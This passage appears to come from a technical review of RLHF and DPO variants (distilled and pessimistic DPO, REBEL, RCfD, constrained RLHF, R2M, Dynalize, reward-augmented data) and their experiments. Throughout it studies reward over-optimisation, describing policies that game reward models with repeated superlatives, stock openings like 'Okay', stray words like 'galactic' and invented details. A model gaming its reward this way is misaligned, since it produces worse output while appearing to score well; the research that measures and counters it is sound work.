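Theorem 1 of Fisch and colleagues shows that, under three conditions, the policy that minimises the distillation loss is the same one that maximises the RLHF objective. The reference model must give every possible response some probability, the training data must cover every possible pair of responses to every prompt, and the rewards must be finite.

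The proof uses the fact, from the derivation of DPO, that the implicit gaps of the best policy under the RLHF objective equal the reward gaps. This policy therefore has zero loss on every pair. Any policy with zero loss must have the same ratio between the probabilities of any two responses as this one. Since the probabilities sum to one, it must be the same policy.

A policy can have zero loss and still be bad if the data compare too few of the responses. Let responses A, B and C be equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let β be 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. But if the data compare only A with B, the loss is zero whenever A is about 2.7 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90% meets that condition, even though C is the worst response. If the data also compare B with C, only the best policy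 has zero loss.

So the data only need to include a chain of pairs linking all the responses, not every pair. Even that is impossible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. In practice, distillation relies on the policy generalising sensibly from the responses in the data to all the others, and the theorem doesn't establish whether it will.

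### Allowing for a wrong reward model

Theorem 1 also takes the reward model as given, including its errors. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version, which considers a set of plausible reward models and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

maximise over π: the minimum over r in the set of [average r under π − average r under π₀] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Subtracting the reference model's average reward removes constant differences between reward models. Without this subtraction, a reward model that gave low scores to everything would always be the worst case.

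Theorem 2 puts this in a form that is easier to train. Let πᵣ be the best policy for a reward model r, so that r equals β log(πᵣ/π₀) plus a constant. Substituting this into the objective cancels the KL penalty and leaves β KL(π₀ ‖ πᵣ). The worst case is therefore the reward model whose best policy is closest to the reference model, and that policy is the solution.

This argument has a gap when the set of reward models is small. The proof swaps the order of the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the set includes every weighted average of its reward models but can fail if it contains only a few separate ones. Suppose one reward model scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, another does the reverse, and the reference model picks each response half the time. The cautious policy is then the reference model, since any move away from it helps under one reward model and hurts under the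 other. But neither reward model's own best policy is the reference model, so the theorem would give the wrong policy.

The KL divergence in Theorem 2 also runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over text from the reference model, not the policy, so it penalises the policy for making the reference model's responses much less likely. If the reference model produces a response 1% of the time and the policy makes it 10⁴³ times rarer, this adds about 1 to KL(π₀ ‖ π) and almost nothing to KL(π ‖ π₀). The added term therefore directly discourages the policy from pushing the probability of good responses towards zero.

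The training loss is the smallest distillation loss across the set of reward models, plus γ × KL(π₀ ‖ π), where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Each batch moves the policy towards whichever reward model it already fits best. The penalty allows pessimism even with one reward model, because it has the same effect as considering every reward model with similar gaps and choosing the one that requires the least change. Fisch and colleagues also add the penalty to ordinary DPO, which gives the gap a finite optimum.

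### The summary-length experiment

The main test uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and human preferences between them. Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on these preferences and treated it as the truth, like the gold judge in the earlier over-optimisation experiments. They then used this oracle to relabel every pair. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens.

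They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained models on each set using six methods.

| Method | Source of the target gap | Added KL penalty | Reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none, the gap grows without limit | no | 0 |
| IPO | a constant | no | 0 |
| p-DPO (pessimistic) | none, but the penalty limits the gap | yes | 0 |
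| d-DPO (distilled) | score difference | no | 1 |
| dp-DPO (distilled, pessimistic) | score difference | yes | 1 |
| e-DPO (ensemble) | score difference from the best-fitting model | yes | 5 |

For e-DPO, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on different subsets of each training set. In these subsets, the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. The policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The researchers trained each policy for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, slightly more than five passes over the data. They used validation data to choose a checkpoint and one of seven values of β from 0.01 to 100 (IPO had its own range). They then evaluated each policy by the oracle's average score for its summaries of new posts.

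The fine-tuned model scored about −1 before preference training, and the methods improved on it substantially at every level of length bias. Fisch and colleagues plot the scores and describe the order of the methods as follows:

| How often the longer summary won in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01); e-DPO was generally best |
| 60% | no significant advantage reported for distillation |
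| 70% and 80% | d-DPO was best and beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01) |

The sets where shorter summaries usually won were the hardest, because the oracle tends to prefer longer ones. The training set where longer summaries won 60% of the time almost matches the oracle's rate of 61%, so it is the closest to unbiased TL;DR data in the experiment. Fisch and colleagues report no difference between the methods on that set, which fits their general summary that distillation and earlier methods perform similarly when the preferences are unbiased.

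The d-DPO result is the strongest evidence for the squared loss. Its reward model learnt from the same skewed pairs as DPO, with no extra information about length, yet the resulting policy did better at both ends of the range. Adding the KL penalty to DPO brought no benefit compared with the distillation methods, so limiting the gap was not enough by itself. Kim and colleagues similarly found that finite targets helped only when they varied with quality.

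The success of e-DPO is harder to credit to pessimism. When Fisch and colleagues checked which of the five reward models each policy matched best, policies trained on data favouring short summaries mostly matched a reward model trained on data favouring long ones, and vice versa. The ensemble helped because the experimenters, knowing that the bias concerned length, had included reward models that didn't share it. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of a single reward model brought no gain. A developer who knew about the bias could more simply have trained DPO on a length-balanced subset, but the comparison doesn't include that option.

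Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* that the need to build its ensembles carefully limits e-DPO's practical use. Their method learns from one reward model and the preference labels together, without a reference model. They report higher average rewards than e-DPO on TL;DR and UltraFeedback.

Every label in the TL;DR experiment agreed with the oracle, and only the selection of pairs was skewed. The results therefore show robustness to a misleading pattern in correct labels, as when a dataset happens to contain many good short answers. They are little evidence of robustness to labellers who choose the wrong answer because it is longer. The reward model would then learn the mistake, and d-DPO would train the policy to reproduce it.

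The significance tests are limited because the error bars cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. Fisch and colleagues checked different random seeds only in pilot studies. All the reward models started from PaLM 2 XS, so the distilled policies may also have benefited from quirks that their reward models shared with the oracle.

### Results on ordinary preference data

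Fisch and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's Helpfulness dataset without introducing any bias, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the fine-tuned model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| d-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| e-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
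| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Fisch and colleagues call the gains modest, which may overstate them. d-DPO and DPO tied exactly in the direct comparison, and it would take about 4,700 comparisons to distinguish the ensemble's 2.8-point lead from chance. These results give little evidence that distillation produces a better model than DPO on ordinary data.

### What happens if training continues

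The proof about degenerate optima concerns where DPO ends up if training never stops, but the experiments compare each method at its best checkpoint. If DPO's summaries got worse after step 4,000, for example, Fisch and colleagues would use the validation data to select an earlier checkpoint. They had an oracle and could have plotted its score throughout training for DPO and d-DPO, but they published no such curve. Their results do show that the KL penalty slows the fall in the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses, with DPO and with distillation. But p-DPO, which has this penalty, did no better than the distillation methods, so keeping the training responses probable did not guarantee better summaries.

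*Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) shows why such a curve matters. The researchers trained a model with DPO on Anthropic's preference data and evaluated it as it moved away from the reference model. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response in unseen pairs kept improving, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. A policy can therefore get better at ranking other models' responses while its own responses get worse.

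The same could happen with distillation, because the squared loss also measures fit only on stored pairs. A policy that closely matches the reward gaps on those pairs may still fit poorly on responses it starts to write later. He and colleagues didn't test a distilled policy, so their experiment doesn't show whether finite targets delay or reduce the fall. Their remedy adds training on the policy's current responses, which is one of several ways to address coverage directly.

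### REBEL: the same regression on new responses

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) independently derived the same squared loss in *REBEL* and used it online. (This is a different Gao from the one who measured the over-optimisation curve.) In each round, the current policy generates two responses to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Training then fits the implicit gap to the score difference, with the current policy as the reference model, and the next round starts from the newly trained policy.

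Gao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a policy matches the gaps on all possible responses, including those unlike its training data. Their theorem requires only a small average squared error ε on pairs like those in training. After T rounds, at least one of the policies produced so far has an average reward that falls short of any rival policy's by at most a constant times

√(1/T) + √(C × ε).

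C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the rival policy's probability to that of the distribution that supplied the training responses. If the rival produces some response 10% of the time and the training distribution produces it 0.001% of the time, C is at least 10,000 and the second term is at least 100√ε, so the bound is useful only if the fit is extremely close. REBEL replaces the impossible condition in Theorem 1 with one that training can meet, but the guarantee is weak for good responses that the policy rarely produces.

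Gao and colleagues also tested REBEL on TL;DR. The results below are averages over three training runs of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. PPO is the standard reinforcement-learning method for RLHF. Iterative DPO applies DPO to new responses and uses the reward model only to decide which response wins.

| Method | Win rate against human summaries | Reward model score | KL from the starting policy |
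|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
| PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

Comparing REBEL with iterative DPO nearly isolates the value of score differences, because both methods use new responses and the same reward model. REBEL's win rate was 7 points higher than iterative DPO's, and 8 points higher in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Both differences are larger than those from distillation on the Helpfulness data.

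The results for DPO on stored pairs look like over-optimisation. The policy's reward score is slightly higher than those of iterative DPO and PPO, but its win rate is about 10 to 14 points lower, and it has moved more than twice as far from the starting policy. At that distance, a high reward score was evidently a less reliable sign of a high win rate. Part of the difference may come from the training data, since DPO learnt from the human preference pairs and the online methods used a separate set of prompts.

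Even online, a policy trained to match score differences can get worse with more training. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three large rounds, each using the best and worst of five responses to every prompt in the dataset. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the score rose from 22.3 to 34.5 in the first round, then fell to 30.4 and 30.0. MT-Bench slipped from 8.13 after the first round to 8.01 after the third, while the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 48.3% to 50.0% and then levelled off at 49.7%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training dataset. The targets could not have prevented this by themselves, because the reference model is reset each round, as in NVIDIA's rounds of RPO.

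## Reward calibration from demonstrations: aiming for a human score

Unlike a target for the implicit gap, a target for the score that the reward model gives a whole response doesn't shift when training resets the reference model. Rita and colleagues set such a target in their 2024 method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), which requires a demonstration for every training prompt, usually a response written by a person. The policy writes its own response, the reward model scores both, and the policy receives

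−(score of the response − score of the demonstration)².

Ordinary reinforcement learning then maximises this quantity, which is never above zero. Suppose the demonstration scores 1.5 and the policy writes three responses.

| Score of the response | Reward under plain maximisation | Reward under RCfD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4.0 | 4.0 | −6.25 |

Training favours responses whose reward is above average. Of these three responses, the one that scores 4.0 is the only one above average under plain maximisation, but the only one below average under RCfD.

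The penalty also grows with the spread of the scores. If half the responses to this prompt score 0.5 and half score 2.5, their average matches the demonstration's score of 1.5, but each response still loses 1 point. RCfD therefore favours responses that consistently score close to the demonstration.

Rita and colleagues argue that developers can't predict what a given KL coefficient will do, so they have to search for a good one with expensive training runs. A demonstration's score, by contrast, is known before training starts. RCfD used no KL penalty in the film-review and summary experiments below.

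### Likelihood of Wikipedia text

The first experiment used a reward that is easy to exploit. Llama 2 7B continued the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia passages, and a frozen copy of the same model scored each continuation by its average log-likelihood per token. The demonstration was the passage's original continuation.

Rita and colleagues wanted to correct language models' known tendency to accumulate errors as they write. The models learn to predict the next token of human text, but when they write, they build on their own earlier tokens. The likelihood of the base model's text fell as the text got longer, while the likelihood of the real articles didn't. Fine-tuning on the articles barely helped.

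The table's distance column shows the KL divergence between the score distributions of human texts and the model's texts, so zero is a perfect match. The last column shows the share of texts that a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model classified as human-written.

| Text | Log-likelihood per token | Distance from human scores | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.95 | – | 0.73 |
| Base model | −2.28 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
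| Plain maximisation | −0.19 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| RCfD | −1.94 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

A log-likelihood of −0.19 corresponds to a typical probability of 83% per token, compared with 14% for human text. The policy achieved this by repeating the same sentences, for example when given an opening about a stone house in Illinois.

RCfD matched the human scores almost exactly, even on texts about twice as long as those in training. But it closed only a quarter of the gap in naturalness between the base model and human writers. Slightly lowering the base model's sampling temperature and excluding the least likely tokens also brought naturalness to 0.33, without any training.

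### Film reviews

In the second experiment, Llama 2 7B continued the first ten tokens of positive reviews from the film site IMDB. The rest of each real review was the demonstration. The reward model was DistilBERT, a small network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The same Llama judge assessed whether each result was positive and whether a person had written it.

| Method | Average reward | Distance from human scores | Judged positive | Judged natural |
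|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | – | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Base model | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning on the reviews | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Plain maximisation | 2.96 | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximisation with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximisation with KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Plain reward maximisation led to clear over-optimisation. The model produced long strings of "beautifully", "superbly" and "brilliantly", which the classifier scored well above real reviews. The model trained with RCfD avoided this and wrote positive reviews far more often than the base model or the fine-tuned one.

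However, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 did slightly better. Its average reward was well above the human one, and the judge found its reviews at least as natural. So the harm began somewhere above the human score, and RCfD stopped earlier than it had to. RCfD's advantage was that it needed no search over β.

### Summaries with and without a length target

The third experiment used 22,000 Reddit posts from TL;DR. The policy was Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-tuned model, and the reward model was a DeBERTa network that the OpenAssistant project had trained on human preferences. Each demonstration was the summary that annotators had confidently preferred from a generated pair, so the target was the score of text that people approved of but hadn't necessarily written.

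| Method | Reward | Tokens | Judged good | Judged factual | Judged natural | Judged verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Alpaca before training | 0.45 | 115 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 3.84 | 128 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Plain maximisation | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
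| Maximisation with a tuned length penalty | 4.68 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| RCfD with a length target | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Without a length target, RCfD matched the demonstrations' scores closely, with a distance of 0.04, but its summaries were more than three times as long. Plain maximisation caused no visible over-optimisation on this task, which Rita and colleagues attribute to a good reward model, so RCfD had none to prevent. Its summaries were longer than those from plain maximisation but no better.

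To shorten the summaries, Rita and colleagues added a second reward equal to minus the number of tokens. The usual approach adds the two rewards with a weight on length, and they had to search for the weight that came closest to the demonstrations. RCfD instead takes the squared distance from the demonstration for each reward separately, rescales both to the same average and spread, and adds them. Without the rescaling, missing the length by 10 tokens would add a penalty of 100, while missing the score by 1 would add a penalty of only 1. RCfD matched both the score and the length without a search.

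Rita and colleagues' overall measure is the sum of the differences between the judge's ratings of a method and its ratings of the demonstrations. The length target reduced this total from 0.76 to 0.30. But 0.29 of the remaining 0.30 comes from ratings better than those of the demonstrations, so the measure counts improvements as errors.

The judge's ratings are also rough. It rated the summaries Alpaca wrote before training as more natural than the demonstrations (0.94 against 0.80). Rita and colleagues warn that its answers depend heavily on the question's wording, and they use it mainly to detect extreme failures.

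### When the human score is the wrong target

RCfD removes the incentive to push scores to extremes, and the film reviews show that this helps when a policy can reach extreme scores only by exploiting the reward model. But a response can also outscore the demonstration because it is better, and RCfD still penalises it. With a good reward model and mediocre demonstrations, the method therefore trains the policy to give up real improvements.

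The opposite problem arises when the policy can't write anything as good as the demonstration. If its best response without exploiting the reward model scores 2 and the demonstration scores 4, RCfD rewards the policy for closing the gap by any means, including exploitation, because the target only discourages exploitation that pushes the score above 4.

All responses with the same score also receive the same reward, whatever their quality. Which of them the policy learns to write depends largely on what it tended to write before. Alpaca's summaries were already long and stayed long. In the Wikipedia experiment, the policy added that the stone house had hosted amateur fencing championships. This detail was almost certainly invented, and a likelihood score does little to favour true details over invented ones. A further target can rule out some of these responses, as the length target did,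 but someone first has to notice the problem and find a way to measure it.

The need for demonstrations also limits the choice of training prompts. Rita and colleagues suggest sampling demonstrations from a stronger model, or training a model to predict the score a demonstration would receive. The second option would let developers use any prompt, but errors in the predicted scores would carry over to the targets.

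### Stopping each reward at its measured peak

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, had earlier tried to measure the right stopping point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches the person's line in the dataset. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

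"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first maximised two rewards, METEOR and intent, separately and without a KL penalty, while tracking a third score that stood for true quality. This quality score rose and then fell, and the paper calls the reward value at its peak the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the paper also fitted a surface to the quality score as a function of both. Taking thresholds from the highest point of that surface worked better than using the two separate peaks. The main runs used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

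The best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring the average of each reward to equal its threshold. Each reward has a weight that changes during training. While the average intent score is below 0.48, its weight rises. Once the average goes above 0.48, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. A version that required each reward to be at least its threshold did almost as well. Both beat ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights, and the best method also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long.

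Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a squared penalty for missing the thresholds, with fixed weights on the two rewards. It resembles RCfD, except that every prompt has the same target, and it did worse than the two best methods. They point out that someone still has to choose the weights. Taken literally, the formula also slightly favours replies with the wrong intent, because the intent score of a single reply is 0 or 1, and its squared distance from 0.48 is 0.23 for the wrong intent and 0.27 for the right one. A threshold on the average intent score doesn't have this effect.

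RCfD would fail on this task for a different reason. Both rewards measure similarity to the human reply, so the human reply scores close to 1 on each. With targets that high, RCfD would push the policy past the proxy points just as plain maximisation does.

Results are sensitive to where the threshold is set. When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered the thresholds by 10%, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. Raising the thresholds by 10% led the policy to over-optimise. If other tasks are as sensitive, a human score will be close to the best stopping point only by chance.

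Finding the proxy points requires a measure of true quality, which developers usually lack. It also took ten training runs, although a search that adjusted the thresholds within a single run also gave good results. Moskovitz and colleagues defined "true" quality as the average of six measures of word overlap and variety. They chose this average because it showed over-optimisation, and did not claim that it reflects human preferences. Their results therefore show that thresholds work when the peak is known. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model, but still used a gold judge to find the peak.

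### Updating the reward model during training

Targets and thresholds limit how far a policy can exploit a reward model, but they don't correct the model's errors. Two methods from 2026 change the reward while the policy is learning.

The first, R2M, appeared in January in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal vectors that the policy computes while processing a prompt and response. A small added module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response, and gives the hidden states more weight as training goes on. After each policy update, R2M forms a new preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, without new human labels. It trains the added module and the final scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra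 loss that spreads out the scores when they become too similar.

Huang and colleagues compared R2M with the same reinforcement learning method using a frozen reward model. With R2M, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 34.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.9% to 24.8% for a smaller Qwen model. On TL;DR summaries, a third model's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The hidden states seem to matter, since replacing them with random noise reduced the Llama result to 25.4%. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave 31.0% for Llama.

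One risk is that the reward model learns from its own judgements. If it overrates flattery, the most flattering response may become the "winner", and the update strengthens the bias. That doesn't seem to have been the main effect here, because the reward model's accuracy on unseen preference pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run, and the R2M policy gave shorter answers than the policy trained with a frozen reward model. The R2M policy also moved further from its reference model, and Huang and colleagues take its higher win rates as evidence that it did so without over-optimising. But they measured win rates on finished models, so we can't tell whether quality had peaked earlier in training.

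### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, did measure quality throughout training. Their method, Dynalize, appeared in October. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one habit at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every new response against the list, and the policy receives

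reward model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Penalties are removed from the list when responses stop triggering them. If two responses both score 4.0 but one triggers two penalties, the penalised response's reward drops to 3.0, whereas RCfD would treat the two as equal. A high-scoring response that triggers no penalties keeps its full reward.

Training compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so a penalty has to be introduced while some responses still lack the penalised pattern. If all 16 responses in a group begin with "Okay", they all lose half a point and the penalty doesn't push the policy to change.

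Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, counselling and creative writing. The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and they measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark that rates simulated conversations from 1 to 6. The creative-writing reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories, and they measured quality with a story-writing benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

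| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, step 200 | With penalties, best | With penalties, step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Training with penalties ended with a lower reward model score but higher quality. Its best checkpoint was also better than the best one without penalties, so early stopping alone would not have matched it. Quality still fell slightly after its peak, which suggests that the penalties slow over-optimisation but don't stop it.

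GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the results, so it might have favoured text that followed its own rules. But two other judges found similar or larger advantages at the end of the counselling runs. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for creative writing. The counselling comparison is also based on only one run of each method.

They also tested whether fixing the reward model would make the penalties unnecessary. They retrained it on the original 30,000 training pairs plus about 15,000 new pairs in which the better response avoided the habits they had found and the worse one showed at least one. A new policy still exploited it, mostly through different habits, and quality again rose and then fell. The retrained reward model was 78.6% accurate on test pairs and the original 78.5%, so test accuracy did not show that their weaknesses differed. The accuracy gain that Huang and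 colleagues report is therefore limited evidence that R2M's reward model is harder to exploit.

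## Reward-augmented data: putting the score into the prompt

RCfD builds a target score into the reward. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) instead puts the target into the prompt and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The method needs a preference dataset with a score for every response. It makes two copies of each preference pair, each with a different target score in the prompt. After training, every prompt includes the highest score, 10 out of 10, as the target.

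Zhang and colleagues, like NVIDIA, criticise DPO for making the model unlearn good responses that were rejected in favour of better ones. They add that DPO also reinforces bad responses that were chosen over worse ones.

### One pair, two training examples

Suppose response A scores 9 and response B scores 8. For a requested score g, the method defines a new reward,

R(x, y, g) = −(g − r(x,y))²,

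and prefers whichever response has the higher R.

| Score requested | R for A | R for B | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | B |

This is the same squared distance as in RCfD, but here it only determines which response is preferred. A pair scored 9 and 1 would get the same kind of labels and the same loss, so the size of the difference appears only in the numbers in the prompts.

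Let a₉ be the implicit gap of A over B when the prompt requests a 9, and a₈ the same gap when it requests an 8. The DPO loss for the two examples is

−log σ(a₉) − log σ(−a₈).

If the policy ignored the requested score, a₉ and a₈ would be equal, and the loss would be smallest when both were zero, so making B less likely would not help. To lower the loss further, the policy has to use the score in the prompt, making A more likely when the requested score is 9 and B more likely when it is 8.

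Ordinary DPO would only push B down relative to A. This method also pushes B up relative to A, and the two pushes partly cancel because the same parameters handle both prompts. But nobody requests an 8 after training, so B benefits only if what the policy learns about it at 8 carries over to requests for a 10.

The method relies on similar generalisation to avoid bad chosen responses. Suppose A scores 9, C scores 1 and D scores 0, and the dataset has two pairs, one with A preferred to D and one with C preferred to D. A policy that always writes C minimises the ordinary DPO loss, since it never writes D. Zhang and colleagues say the ideal conditioned policy always writes A when the prompt requests a 9. The new examples don't guarantee this, because none of them compares A with C at that score. The policy has to learn that C is wrong for a 9 from examples where C is preferred when the prompt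 requests a 1.

### Results against ordinary DPO

Zhang and colleagues trained five open models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores from 1 to 10. One of them, SPPO, was a version of Gemma-2-9B that had already been preference-trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scores on Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | Augmented DPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | Augmented DPO |
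|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.7 | 18.8 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 20.9 | 21.5 | 31.2 | 24.3 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 28.7 | 31.2 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 49.2 | 50.7 | 59.3 | 42.8 | 35.8 | 43.9 |
| SPPO | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 40.4 | 49.0 |

Augmented data beat ordinary DPO on both benchmarks for every model, by 2.5 to 9.7 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, augmented data improved all five models, while ordinary DPO made three of them worse. The differences were small on MT-Bench (0.3 points at most) and on six academic tests, where the average rose by less than one point for four models and fell slightly for Mistral.

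GPT-4 scored the training data, and models of the same family commonly judge these benchmarks. Prompting for a score of 10 therefore means asking for text that GPT-4 would score highly, whether or not it deserves the score. Mistral's AlpacaEval answers were 38% longer with augmented data than with ordinary DPO, and SPPO's were 65% longer. Qwen2 provides the clearest evidence of improvement, because its win rate rose by nearly ten points while its answers stayed the same length.

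### Is it the conditioning or the extra data?

Augmentation doubles the number of training examples and changes the test-time prompt, and either change could explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations, mostly on Qwen2-7B.

| Training of Qwen2-7B | Score requested at test time | Length-adjusted win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none | 21.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4 |
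| Augmented data | 10 | 31.2 |
| Augmented data | 8 | 28.7 |
| Augmented data | 6 | 25.6 |
| Augmented data from half the prompts | 10 | 29.6 |
| Augmented data without high-scoring rejected responses as goals | 10 | 29.4 |
| Augmented data with scores from a DPO model | 10 | 32.6 |

Asking the ordinary DPO model for a 10 raised its win rate by three points, so the prompt accounts for part of the gain but not most of it. The augmented model also responded to the requested score, doing worse when the prompt asked for an 8 or a 6.

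Augmenting only half the prompts gives as many examples as the original dataset, and for Qwen2 it kept over four-fifths of the improvement. For Gemma-2-9B it kept less than a third, with a win rate of 53.1% compared with 50.7% for ordinary DPO and 59.3% for the full augmented set. The half-size set has only half as many different prompts, so this is a hard test for the method. A run of ordinary DPO with twice as many training steps would also have been useful.

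The last two rows show that leaving out the high-scoring rejected responses as goals reduced the gain by less than two points. Preserving good rejected responses, the explanation Zhang and colleagues started from, therefore seems to account for little of the improvement in win rates. They did find that ordinary DPO greatly lowered the probability of rejected responses with scores of 5 or more, and that their method largely prevented this.

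For the final row, they trained a model with ordinary DPO, used its implicit rewards as the scores, and trained Qwen2 again from the start. The resulting model did slightly better on AlpacaEval than the one trained with GPT-4's scores, but slightly worse on Arena-Hard. A DPO model learns its implicit rewards only from which response was preferred in each pair, so much of the benefit seems to come from training the policy to distinguish levels of quality, even without a judge's scores to define them.

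### The theoretical guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one, measured by R with the highest score requested. With high probability, the shortfall is at most

(1/√N) × [(√6/4) × (1 + e^B)² × (C² + 1) × ι + KL(π* ‖ π₀)].

N is the number of augmented examples, π* is the best policy, B is the range of R, and ι grows slowly with the variety of reward functions considered. C measures coverage, which here means how well the examples determine rewards for the responses that matter when the prompt specifies the highest score. Quadrupling N halves the bound if the other terms stay about the same.

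The proof assumes that the set of reward functions considered is convex and compact and contains the true one, that rewards are bounded, and that C is finite. It also requires an added supervised loss, which the experiments left out. Parts of the proof come from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, where that loss protects against overoptimisation.

The theorem also assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to R. For a request of 9, A would then beat B 73% of the time, but the method always labels A the winner. The constants are also enormous. With scores from 1 to 10, R ranges from −81 to 0, which makes (1 + e^B)² about 10⁷⁰. The theorem shows that the method converges in principle, but it gives no useful guarantee for a dataset of 60,000 pairs. C may also be large where a small C matters most, because few responses in the data score 10.

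### Choosing pairs by score difference

Augmentation uses every pair, while other methods use the scores to choose which pairs to train on and then run DPO as usual. A common selection recipe samples five responses to each prompt and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one.

A larger score difference isn't always better. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200, which widens the difference, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse. They then trained 84 policies on pairs from different points in the score distribution. The best pairs usually matched a response two standard deviations above the prompt's average with another two standard deviations below it. This gave the Llama model a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairing two good responses,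 one and two standard deviations above the average, gave 34.6%. Pairing the extremes produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting.

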